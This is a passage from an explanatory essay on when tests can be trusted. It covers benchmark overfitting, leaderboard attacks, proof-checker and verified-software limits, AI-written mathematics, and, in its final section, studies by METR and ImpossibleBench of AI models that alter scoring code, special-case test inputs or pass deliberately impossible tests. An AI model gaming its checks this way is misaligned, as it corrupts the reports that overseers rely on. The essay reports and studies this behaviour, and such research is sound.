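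The new pictures were therefore probably harder, and further experiments supported this. Recht and colleagues had asked several workers whether each candidate picture belonged to its category. On a test set built from the pictures that the most workers had accepted, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original set and about 14 points higher than on the main new set. The pictures in both new sets were all correctly labelled. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a statistical bias in how the main new set had been matched to the original on the share of workers who accepted each picture. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

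These studies can't exclude every kind of overfitting. If years of reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would not have changed and later models would not have lost more than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues point out that testing for this would require new items from exactly the same source as the old ones, such as a withheld half of the original test set.

### The Kaggle competitions

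Kaggle had in effect been running that experiment for years. It splits each competition's test set in two, usually at random. During the competition, contestants see only their scores on the public part. Their scores on the private part, revealed at the end, decide the winner. When the split is random, neither part should be much harder than the other, so a large gap between the two scores would suggest overfitting.

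*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions and some with tens of thousands. It looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy. In all but one of these, the two scores rose together and were nearly equal. In the exception, the organisers had not split the data properly.

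Among the top tenth of submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public items, the scores differed by about one point in two of the four largest competitions, but the public score was too high in only one of these. A stricter statistical test showed more gaps than chance would produce, though they were usually small. The competitions with large gaps had very small test sets or non-random splits. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) similarly cites work in which overfitting was common on data sets of about 1,000 items or fewer.

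Some clear failures don't show up in the averages. Nearly 2,000 people took part in a Kaggle contest to find signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in physics data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team that finished first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the private one. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its program's settings semi-automatically to raise the score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores still generally move in parallel, but with considerable variation.

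### Why researchers overfit so little

One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers are in effect following the Ladder if they use a test set only to check whether their latest system clearly beats the previous best. Another explanation is that researchers choose from a fairly small number of familiar methods, so their final choice can't depend much on the particular test items.

Bertran and colleagues tested both ideas with AI research agents based on Claude Opus. One agent developed a model, using scores on a validation set to choose between versions. Another agent then summarised the method in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent received the summary and the training data, but not the validation data or the original code. Across eight data sets, the fresh agents' models largely matched the originals, even with only 32 tokens. In a separate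 experiment, agents that learned only whether each version was an improvement did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

A short summary limits overfitting because only so many short summaries are possible. But counting all of them gives a weak guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the margin of error for a 32-token summary is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose, but argue that real summaries come from a much smaller set of standard choices.

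They also made the agents overfit by giving them access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of the 102 points where the agents set a new record, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on data the agents never saw. These gains disappeared when fresh agents worked from short summaries. The low rate of overfitting in ordinary research therefore depends partly on how researchers behave, and it may not carry over to an optimiser that maximises only the score.

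Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of using the test set to choose hyperparameters, which textbooks forbid. *Hyperparameters* are settings for the training process, such as how quickly a model adjusts to its mistakes. In each run, they trained a model with 30 random combinations of settings and compared the combination that did best on the test set with the one that did best on a separate validation set.

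Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but usually only slightly. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same combination of settings in nearly half the runs. In 20 of the 24 cases that Fregonara and colleagues report in most detail, the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The rankings barely changed if everyone tuned on the test set, but a team that did so alone would have an unfair advantage. Thirty attempts put only mild pressure on the test set, and a few settings that affect the whole model can't store individual answers. By contrast, models that the researchers trained directly on the test items got almost all of them right.

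### Benchmarks with several criteria

Language models learn from huge collections of text, so a published test question may be in their training data and therefore no longer held out. Even if the questions stay secret, benchmarks for language models often report results on many tasks, which gives developers more feedback than a single score would.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this weakens the Ladder's protection. In one of their examples, developers submit three models in order, with these error rates:

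| Model | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% |

On a leaderboard that averages the two tasks, B counts as an improvement on A, but C does not count as a new record. If users can weight the tasks as they like, C is also a new record, because it is the best model for anyone who cares only about the second task. More submissions then receive a reply, and each reply reveals some information about the test items.

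For a fixed number of criteria, the number of test items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the number of test items needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of programs that sent each question to one of two language models at random, and combined these programs by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. They counted a "false winner" when the final program came first on the reused questions but not on questions held back from the attack. On HELM Lite, this happened in 0.8 per cent of trials when the attacker saw the overall score only when it set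 a new record. It happened in 99.2 per cent when the attacker saw the separate task scores of every program that no earlier one had beaten on every task. Across the four benchmarks, the averages were 49 per cent in the first case and 95 per cent in the second.

These were deliberate attacks, most of them allowed up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development. The reassuring results from image benchmarks and Kaggle mostly concern single scores, so they are only weak evidence about benchmarks that publish many scores.

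### When faking costs more than doing the work

A test can also be reliable because cheating on it is at least as hard as passing it fairly, as betulaster's professor said of good exams. For five published multiplications, a lookup table is easier to write than a multiplication program. For 10,000, the table would be far longer than the program and somebody would still have to find all the answers, so a contractor who wanted to save effort would write the program.

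The formula for held-out tests can make this precise. Suppose a tester draws 100,000 random multiplications and publishes them all, but accepts only programs of at most 100 bytes in an agreed programming language. There are fewer than 2⁸⁰¹ such programs, and the tester has fixed this set before drawing the tests. Using 2⁸⁰¹ as *k* in the calculation for programs that pass every test gives 95 per cent confidence that any passing program has an error rate below about 0.6 per cent. This holds even if the program's author studied every test, because 100 bytes can't hold 100,000 answers. With only 10,000 tests, the limit rises to 5.6 per cent.

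Held-out items don't protect against a program that passes by an easy shortcut. Suppose a bank tests a fraud detector on random payments, of which one in a thousand is fraudulent. A program that always answers "honest" is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and would do just as well on new payments. Its measured accuracy is correct, but accuracy is a poor proxy for catching fraud.

Faking may also require different skills from honest work. Breaking into the university's computer to copy the exam questions takes considerable ability, but it doesn't require knowing probability theory. Even a student who could have learned the subject may not have done so, which matters to an employer who needs someone who already knows it. One student who works out the pattern of the questions can also easily share it with a whole class.

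If a task becomes harder while its test stays the same, faking a solution also becomes easier relative to doing the work honestly. This is another reason why false acceptances are more common on hard tasks. A more capable optimiser may also find a fake that earlier ones could not.

### Secret, random and multiple tests

A tester can make faking harder without writing a better test. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) compares several ways to do this, all of which have drawbacks.

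*Secrecy* stops people from preparing for the exact test. It works only if they understand the goal well enough to aim for it without knowing the measure, because otherwise the rewards will seem arbitrary. Secrecy wears off, since people can infer the measure from who receives rewards, and managers whose own performance depends on the results have a reason to reveal it. Schools therefore write new exams every year, but Manheim notes that some students still gain an unfair advantage from knowing the usual types of question, which is how betulaster passed. Secrecy also reduces trust, because people can't check that a hidden measure is fair.

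With *randomisation*, everyone can know the rules but not which items will be tested. Suppose an exam covers ten of a course's 50 topics. If the teacher announces the ten, a student can learn only those and get full marks. If the teacher draws them at random after the students have finished studying, a student who has learned 30 topics will answer six out of ten on average, the same proportion as they know of the whole course.

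The main drawback is that marks depend partly on luck. In this example, a student's mark will typically differ from six by about 1.4, so two students who have each learned 30 topics could easily get five and seven. A longer exam would reduce the effect of luck but take more time to sit and mark. Manheim warns that people may see random rewards as unfair, and that uncertainty about what counts can weaken their motivation. The technique suits software better, since concerns about fairness and motivation don't apply to programs and a computer can easily run thousands of tests.

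*Multiple metrics* make it harder to gain by neglecting whatever a test leaves out. If reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's rating, science, art and physical education count for nothing. Manheim suggests that even a crude measure of a neglected subject, such as the time a school spends on art, can help. But testers have to work out how people might game each new measure, and more measures make it harder for honest participants to know what to aim for. Adding measures also doesn't help if the same trick works on all of them. Testing more subjects doesn't stop students from copying answers, and the extra exams take up teaching time.

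Measuring more criteria leaves fewer gaps to exploit, but Allouah and Duchi's results suggest that publishing each result separately uses up the test items faster. A tester can avoid some of this by combining the measurements into a single score with a fixed formula and publishing only new records. Developers then learn less about what to fix, and the attacks still produced false winners about half the time on average. If developers need detailed results, a tester can provide them on one set of items and keep another set for the final decision, as Kaggle does.

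## Proof checkers and verified software

Ten thousand random tests can show that a multiplication program rarely fails, while a proof can show that it never does. But proofs can contain mistakes, and a proof that a program works is often longer and more tedious than the program, so few people would check one by hand. Programmers and mathematicians therefore use *proof assistants*, programs that help people write proofs and check every step. Widely used ones include Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, which was called Coq until 2025.

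### How a kernel checks a proof

The *kernel* is the part of a proof assistant that checks proofs. It contains a fixed set of logical rules and accepts a proof only if every step follows from those rules, stated axioms or theorems it has already accepted.

Lean's main library defines a number as even if it equals *k* + *k* for some *k*, so a proof that 6 is even has to supply a value of *k* that works. The kernel accepts the proof if it supplies 3, because 3 + 3 is 6, and rejects it if it supplies 4, because 4 + 4 is 8. A proof of a hard theorem may have a huge number of steps, but the kernel checks them all in the same mechanical way, whoever or whatever wrote them.

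The check is therefore reliable even if whatever produces the proof is powerful, badly written or dishonest. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, and consider it a natural fit for mathematics done with AI. A correct kernel accepts a proof only if the statement follows from the rules, but it can't confirm every true statement. Kurt Gödel published a theorem in 1931 showing that any consistent set of rules that a computer can apply, if it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements without a proof.

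### What the verdict rests on

The *trusted base* is everything that has to be right for an accepted proof to count:

| Part of the trusted base | How it could fail | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The logic | The rules allow someone to prove a contradiction | A proof that the rules are consistent if a form of set theory is |
| The kernel | A programming mistake lets through a step that the rules forbid | A second checker by different programmers |
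| The hardware | A memory error turns a rejection into an acceptance | Another run on a different machine |
| Added axioms | Someone assumes the very thing they claim to prove | A list of every axiom the proof uses |
| The formal statement | It means something other than what its author intended | People who read the statement and the definitions it uses |

Software can help with everything in the table except the formal statement, which somebody has to read and understand.

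How much a user should check depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out a series of increasingly strict checks. In everyday work, a user looks for two blue ticks beside the theorem. These appear even if the theorem depends on an earlier one that nobody has finished proving, because Lean allows users to fill a gap in a proof with the word "sorry". A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem reveals such gaps and any other assumptions. A separate program can then recheck the stored proof.

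For the strictest check, the user writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment, checks it with the kernel, a second checker or both, and confirms that it proves the trusted statement. The manual recommends this for high-risk cases such as competitions with large prizes. It also classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious, alongside code that deliberately exploits bugs. Even this check relies on the logic, the isolation, comparator itself, a correct statement in the trusted file, and the absence of a bug that affects all the checkers at once.

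### An easy proof of the twin prime conjecture

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Mathematicians have tried to prove it for well over a century. One way to state it is that for every number *N*, there are two different primes *p* and *q*, both greater than *N*, with (*p* − *q*)² ≤ 4. The square is there so that it doesn't matter which prime is larger. Someone might write this in Lean as follows:

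```
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) : ∃ p q : ℕ,
  p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧ (p - q)^2 ≤ 4
```

The symbol ℕ means that *N*, *p* and *q* are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). There are no negative natural numbers, so Lean's subtraction gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. In Lean, 5 − 7 is therefore 0 for natural numbers, which makes the theorem easy to prove:

1. Choose a prime *p* greater than *N*. Euclid proved that there always is one.
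2. Choose a prime *q* greater than *p*, which exists for the same reason.
3. Since *p* is less than *q*, Lean's *p* − *q* is 0, and 0² is at most 4.

If *N* is 100, the primes 101 and 1,009 satisfy the conditions, although they are 908 apart. The kernel correctly accepts this proof because the formal statement is true. The proof needs no unusual axioms, and any number of independent checkers would also accept it. But the statement only amounts to Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Replacing the last two conditions with *q* = *p* + 2 would avoid the subtraction and state the real conjecture.

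Researchers make such mistakes in the problem collections they use to compare automatic provers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that natural-number subtraction had changed the meaning of several problems in two collections, FormalMath and ProverBench. In a third collection, CombiBench, an earlier version of one problem expressed that *N* was the smallest period of a repeating pattern by assuming that no smaller number was a period. But every pattern repeats after 0 steps, so the assumption was impossible to satisfy. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics.

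Other mistakes, such as missing brackets, make a statement impossible to prove as written. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 such statements in the miniF2F collection. These mistakes make provers look weaker than they are, but they don't produce false acceptances, as mistakes that make a problem too easy do.

When the problems are hard, proofs of mistranslated statements can outnumber real successes, as false passes can with any unsound check. If translation mistakes made 20 of 1,000 open problems easy, and a prover could solve 1 per cent of the rest, about two thirds of its 30 or so solutions would be worthless, even though the kernel worked correctly.

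Some systems now write the formal statement as well as the proof. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language, and the system translates it into Lean and develops a proof. A person should then check the translation. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, because a theorem that takes thousands of lines to prove may take only a few to state. But those lines can depend on many definitions, any of which may contain a mistake like the one with subtraction.

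### Faults in Lean's kernel

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, both Lean and Nanoda, an independently written checker, had accepted it.

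The disproof exploited a fault in how Lean's kernel handled certain data type definitions. According to the developers' timeline, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

Nanoda did not have the same fault. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that a single proof can exploit both the fault in Lean and an unrelated fault in another checker, as Kumar had demonstrated. The risk from a proof designed to get past both checkers therefore cannot be calculated by multiplying their error rates. That method works only if their failures are independent, in which case two checkers that each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million would both accept only one in a trillion.

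Six days before that fix, the developers had repaired another kernel fault. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting the fault required hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect the strictest check. In September the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), in which a nonsensical proof received Lean's blue ticks. The fault that allowed this was in a text-handling function outside the kernel, and the firm had found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

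These faults are little reason to doubt proofs that people write in good faith, because ordinary mathematics is unlikely to trigger them by accident. They matter more when a program searches for anything the checker will accept, and language models seem to be making them easier to find. A user who no longer trusts an old verdict can recheck the stored proof with the corrected kernel, without needing to know how its author found it.

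### Testing verified software

Software is *verified* when somebody has proved that it meets a formal specification. Researchers can find out how much verification helps by testing verified and ordinary programs in the same way.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, did this for compilers, which translate programs into instructions that a processor can run. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs, avoiding code whose result the language leaves open. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translated versions and compared the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong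 instructions for others.

One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had used Coq to prove that its translation preserves a program's behaviour. The proof did not cover its early errors. Some were in the front end, which reads the program in and was still unverified. In another case, the formal description of a processor left out the limit on the size of numbers inside an instruction, so CompCert produced invalid instructions.

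The middle part of a compiler rewrites programs to make them faster. Csmith found bugs in this part of every compiler in the study except CompCert, whose middle part is verified. In GCC, most of the bugs that the researchers could locate were in the middle part. By early 2011, the latest version of CompCert was the only compiler in the study for which Csmith could find no wrong instructions, after about six years of processor time.

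That alone would be weak evidence. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that a generator may stop finding bugs because its programs never exercise some parts of the compiler. After Csmith had apparently run out of bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods found many more. The comparison with ordinary compilers is stronger evidence, because the same generator had found plenty of bugs in them. The comparison is not perfectly fair, though, since CompCert used fewer and simpler compiler optimisations, which left fewer opportunities for mistakes.

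Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several computers cooperate: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, tested it and found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
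| The verification tools | 2 |

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, which are the hardest part of such systems to get right. But the 16 bugs they did find elsewhere could crash servers, lose data or give clients wrong results. For example, the proof of a storage protocol may assume that saving a file either succeeds or does nothing, but a crash halfway through can leave a damaged file. Most of the bugs were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, so Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test those boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16.

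More recent tests of a verified file-compression program written in Lean had a similar result. *who watches the watchers* describes running the program on large numbers of malformed files. The tests found a memory fault in the Lean runtime and a way to crash the program's archive reader, which had no specification. Both faults were in code that the proofs did not cover.

### The assumptions behind seL4

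seL4 is the small core of an operating system, and controls which programs may use which parts of a computer. Such a core is also called a kernel, but it has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described a proof in Isabelle that its 8,700 lines of C do what a more abstract specification requires. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144.

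The project publishes what the proof assumes. The original proof and its later explanations mention these assumptions:

- The compiler translates the C correctly.
- The parts written directly in processor instructions are right.
- The hardware works as described, and nobody has tampered with it.
- seL4 correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold temporary copies of data.
- The start-up code leaves the computer in the state that the proof expects.
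- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are switched off or trustworthy.

Researchers have since proved some of these assumptions. In 2013, they showed for one type of processor that the compiled instructions match the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. Other assumptions are harder to remove. No proof about C code can show that a particular chip has no manufacturing defect, and a separate proof that seL4 keeps data confidential does not cover leaks through timing.

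### Can anyone prove that a machine will work?

Philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about these limits long before CompCert or seL4. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs of programs could not earn the trust people place in mathematical theorems. Mathematicians often publish mistaken proofs, they said, and a theorem becomes trustworthy because other people read, discuss, simplify and use it. They thought nobody would do that for thousands of pages of tedious detail about one program. They imagined a programmer who submits a program to an automatic verifier and gets back only the word "VERIFIED", and asked what the programmer had learned.

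The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, and that this is not something to settle by an election. That is true, but it doesn't explain how anyone can tell. Proof kernels provide a better answer, because nobody has to read every line of a proof if many people have read, used and attacked the small program that checks it. The social process still matters, but it applies to the kernel, the library and the statement of the theorem. It took three days for someone to isolate the fault in the supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

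De Millo and colleagues also objected that the specification of a real system would be long, complicated and liable to change, so a proof would only connect one complicated text with another. This objection has held up better, judging by the three specification bugs in the distributed systems. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on Lipton's blog, discusses CompCert under the heading "Formal Methods as Bugscreen".

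In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a proof can show that a program agrees with its specification, but not that the model of the world on which both depend is accurate. In October 1960, for example, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack when its radar had detected the rising moon. The designers had used a model of the sky in which large objects coming over the horizon were missiles.

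Fetzer (1988) objected to verification itself in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that a program can be an abstract text or a cause of events in a physical machine. In his view, logic can prove things about the text with certainty, but what the machine will do is an empirical question, so verification can never guarantee performance. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal in protest, arguing that the article misrepresented what people who verify programs claim to do. The logician Jon Barwise gave a more measured reply in 1989, pointing out that all applied mathematics has this gap between the model and the thing it describes. Engineers' calculations about a bridge also concern a model of the bridge, and they are still useful.

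Fetzer was right that no proof can make a machine certain to work. This leaves open how much a proof reduces the risk, which is also an empirical question. The evidence from CompCert and the distributed systems is encouraging for the parts that the proofs covered. Those studies also suggest that Smith's worry matters more in practice than Fetzer's, because the bugs they found came from unverified code, faulty tools, and models or specifications that left something out, rather than from physical breakdowns.

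### Mathematics written by machines

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some results without one could contain errors.

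The warning soon proved necessary. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more to repair proofs and correct claims. Within two days, OpenAI had withdrawn or revised 17 manuscripts, about 2 per cent of the total. The share with errors could be much higher, because few people had had time to read them. A kernel would reject an argument with a sign error, but only if somebody had written the argument in Lean.

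Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told *Scientific American* he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable. He was concerned about the majority that had no Lean proof, and he expected some of these to contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

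A Lean proof can also give false confidence about the paper that accompanies it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, finding the solution took about 88 hours and formalising and verifying it took 17. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof and the written proof differ.

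Bastounis and colleagues' simplest example of how this can happen is the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At *x* = 0, the correct expression is 1 and the faulty one is −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

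The model had an incentive to change the argument. If the only test is whether Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, a model can pass by repairing a mistake or finding a different argument, but it fails if it faithfully translates a wrong one.

The differences in the Navier–Stokes proof are more technical. To bound one function, the paper uses four extra derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean result needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

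Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no computer can do for all programs. Their result applies to a method that would work for every text. A mathematician can still compare one paper with one Lean proof, although Bastounis and colleagues found this work delicate and very slow.

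Whether a Lean proof is enough therefore depends on what the reader wants. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system that formalised seven theorems on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, argues that when AI has discovered a proof, the formal version, not the prose, guarantees correctness. This is right for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided that the trusted base is sound and the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods to use elsewhere. For that purpose, Lean's check is only a proxy, because it doesn't show that the argument in the paper works or that anyone can understand it. For example, a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

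In late October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether an important theory in physics has a rigorous mathematical foundation. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered it, so outside mathematicians could not follow the argument or check the statement it was supposed to prove.

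## What AI systems do to the tests they are scored on

Few tasks outside mathematics come with a statement that a proof checker can use, so developers judge most of AI systems' work with tests. They also use the results to train the systems. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program accepts or rejects each one, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. This is search with feedback, and it can try far more candidates than a human programmer would write.

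When a model passes 80 per cent of a set of programming tasks, people tend to conclude that it can do most work of that kind. That conclusion relies on at least four links:

- The scoring program ran as its designers intended.
- The tests accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones.
- The model worked out its solutions instead of recalling them or looking them up.
- Whoever calculated the score had a sensible rule for attempts that broke the instructions.

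In 2025 and 2026, evaluators found cases in which each of these links failed.

### Scoring that a model can see or change

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes AI models that got high scores by altering the scoring code or finding the reference answer it used. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, calls this *reward hacking*. It saw the behaviour in models from several developers and studied OpenAI's o3 most closely.

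On HCAST, a collection of software tasks, o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7 per cent of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of at least about 30 per cent, and on one task it did so in every run. The model could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to consider bypassing it.

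This comparison is not a controlled experiment. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and that the two sets used different software to connect the model to its task. METR also searched for gaming differently in each set. On RE-Bench, staff first checked suspiciously high scores, then read every run of the tasks where they had found gaming. On HCAST, another AI model flagged suspicious runs for staff to check. When METR tried both methods on an older model's runs, each missed cases that the other found, so the true rates may be higher.

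METR tested whether different instructions would stop o3 from gaming the scoring on one task, running each version 20 times. Asking the model to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect. When the instructions described the work as research with real-world consequences, o3 still gamed the scoring in 14 of 20 runs. Misunderstanding does not fully explain this behaviour. After o3 produced one plan to game the scoring, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention. It answered "no" every time, although on some other tasks it reliably answered "yes".

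People paid to do the same tasks could also have gained by gaming the scoring, but METR knows of only one who did it the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions used them.

METR's staff had to judge whether each suspicious score was legitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided most of that work by changing tests so that no correct program could pass. For example, if the task was to return the largest number in a list, a changed test might require the answer 5 for the list 3, 8, 5. The instructions told each model to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if the tests contradicted it. A model that passed had therefore not followed the written task.

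The researchers used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source Python projects, and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. In the *one-off* version of each task, they changed the expected result of a single test. In the *conflicting* version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that both the original human fix and the unchanged program failed the altered tests.

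Zhong and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the average pass rate was 38 per cent. GPT-5's results show how much the rate depended on the conditions:

| Tasks | Conditions | GPT-5's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 66% |
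| SWE-bench, conflicting | Option to stop and call for a person | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 92% |

These rates are not estimates of how many passes on ordinary tests are false, because the researchers had removed every honest way to pass. In some cases, they also could not tell whether a model was making excuses or had misunderstood the task. Contrary to what many people would expect, the models gamed the impossible versions of easy tasks more often than the impossible versions of hard ones.

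Instructions made much more difference here than in METR's experiment. For o3, the strictest wording reduced gaming on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. That wording gave the model an acceptable alternative, which was to stop and explain the fault, whereas METR's instructions only told o3 how to do the task. Giving o3 the option to call for a person also cut its gaming rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 49 to 12 per cent, which supports this explanation, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

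Hiding the tests cut gaming to almost zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write programs that treated the test inputs as special cases. Zhong and colleagues also found that, averaged over the models, retries with feedback raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 per cent and the gaming rate on the conflicting ones from 33 to 38 per cent.

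### Tests that reject correct work

Even when nobody interferes with the scoring, the tests may be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the collection's 500 tasks, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

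| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests require a detail of the solution that the task does not mention | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the task does not ask for | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests used a new function whose name the description never gave. A programmer who fixed the fault but gave the function a different name would fail the tests.

OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 per cent of the 500, and OpenAI did not report a rate for the rest, so the audit does not show that most of the collection is faulty. The audit was also more likely to find tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work, because it started with tasks that a model had failed.

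OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the task description did not specify, and the model wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced that setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, each of these models could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the task description.

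A test that rejects correct work makes scores too low, and it also makes a pass weaker evidence of skill. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task. In 10 of them it recalls the published fix, and in another 45 it works out a correct fix. A fair test accepts all 55. A test that requires a name the task doesn't state accepts the 10 recalled fixes, but perhaps only one of the other 45 happens to use that name, so 10 of the 11 passes come from recall.

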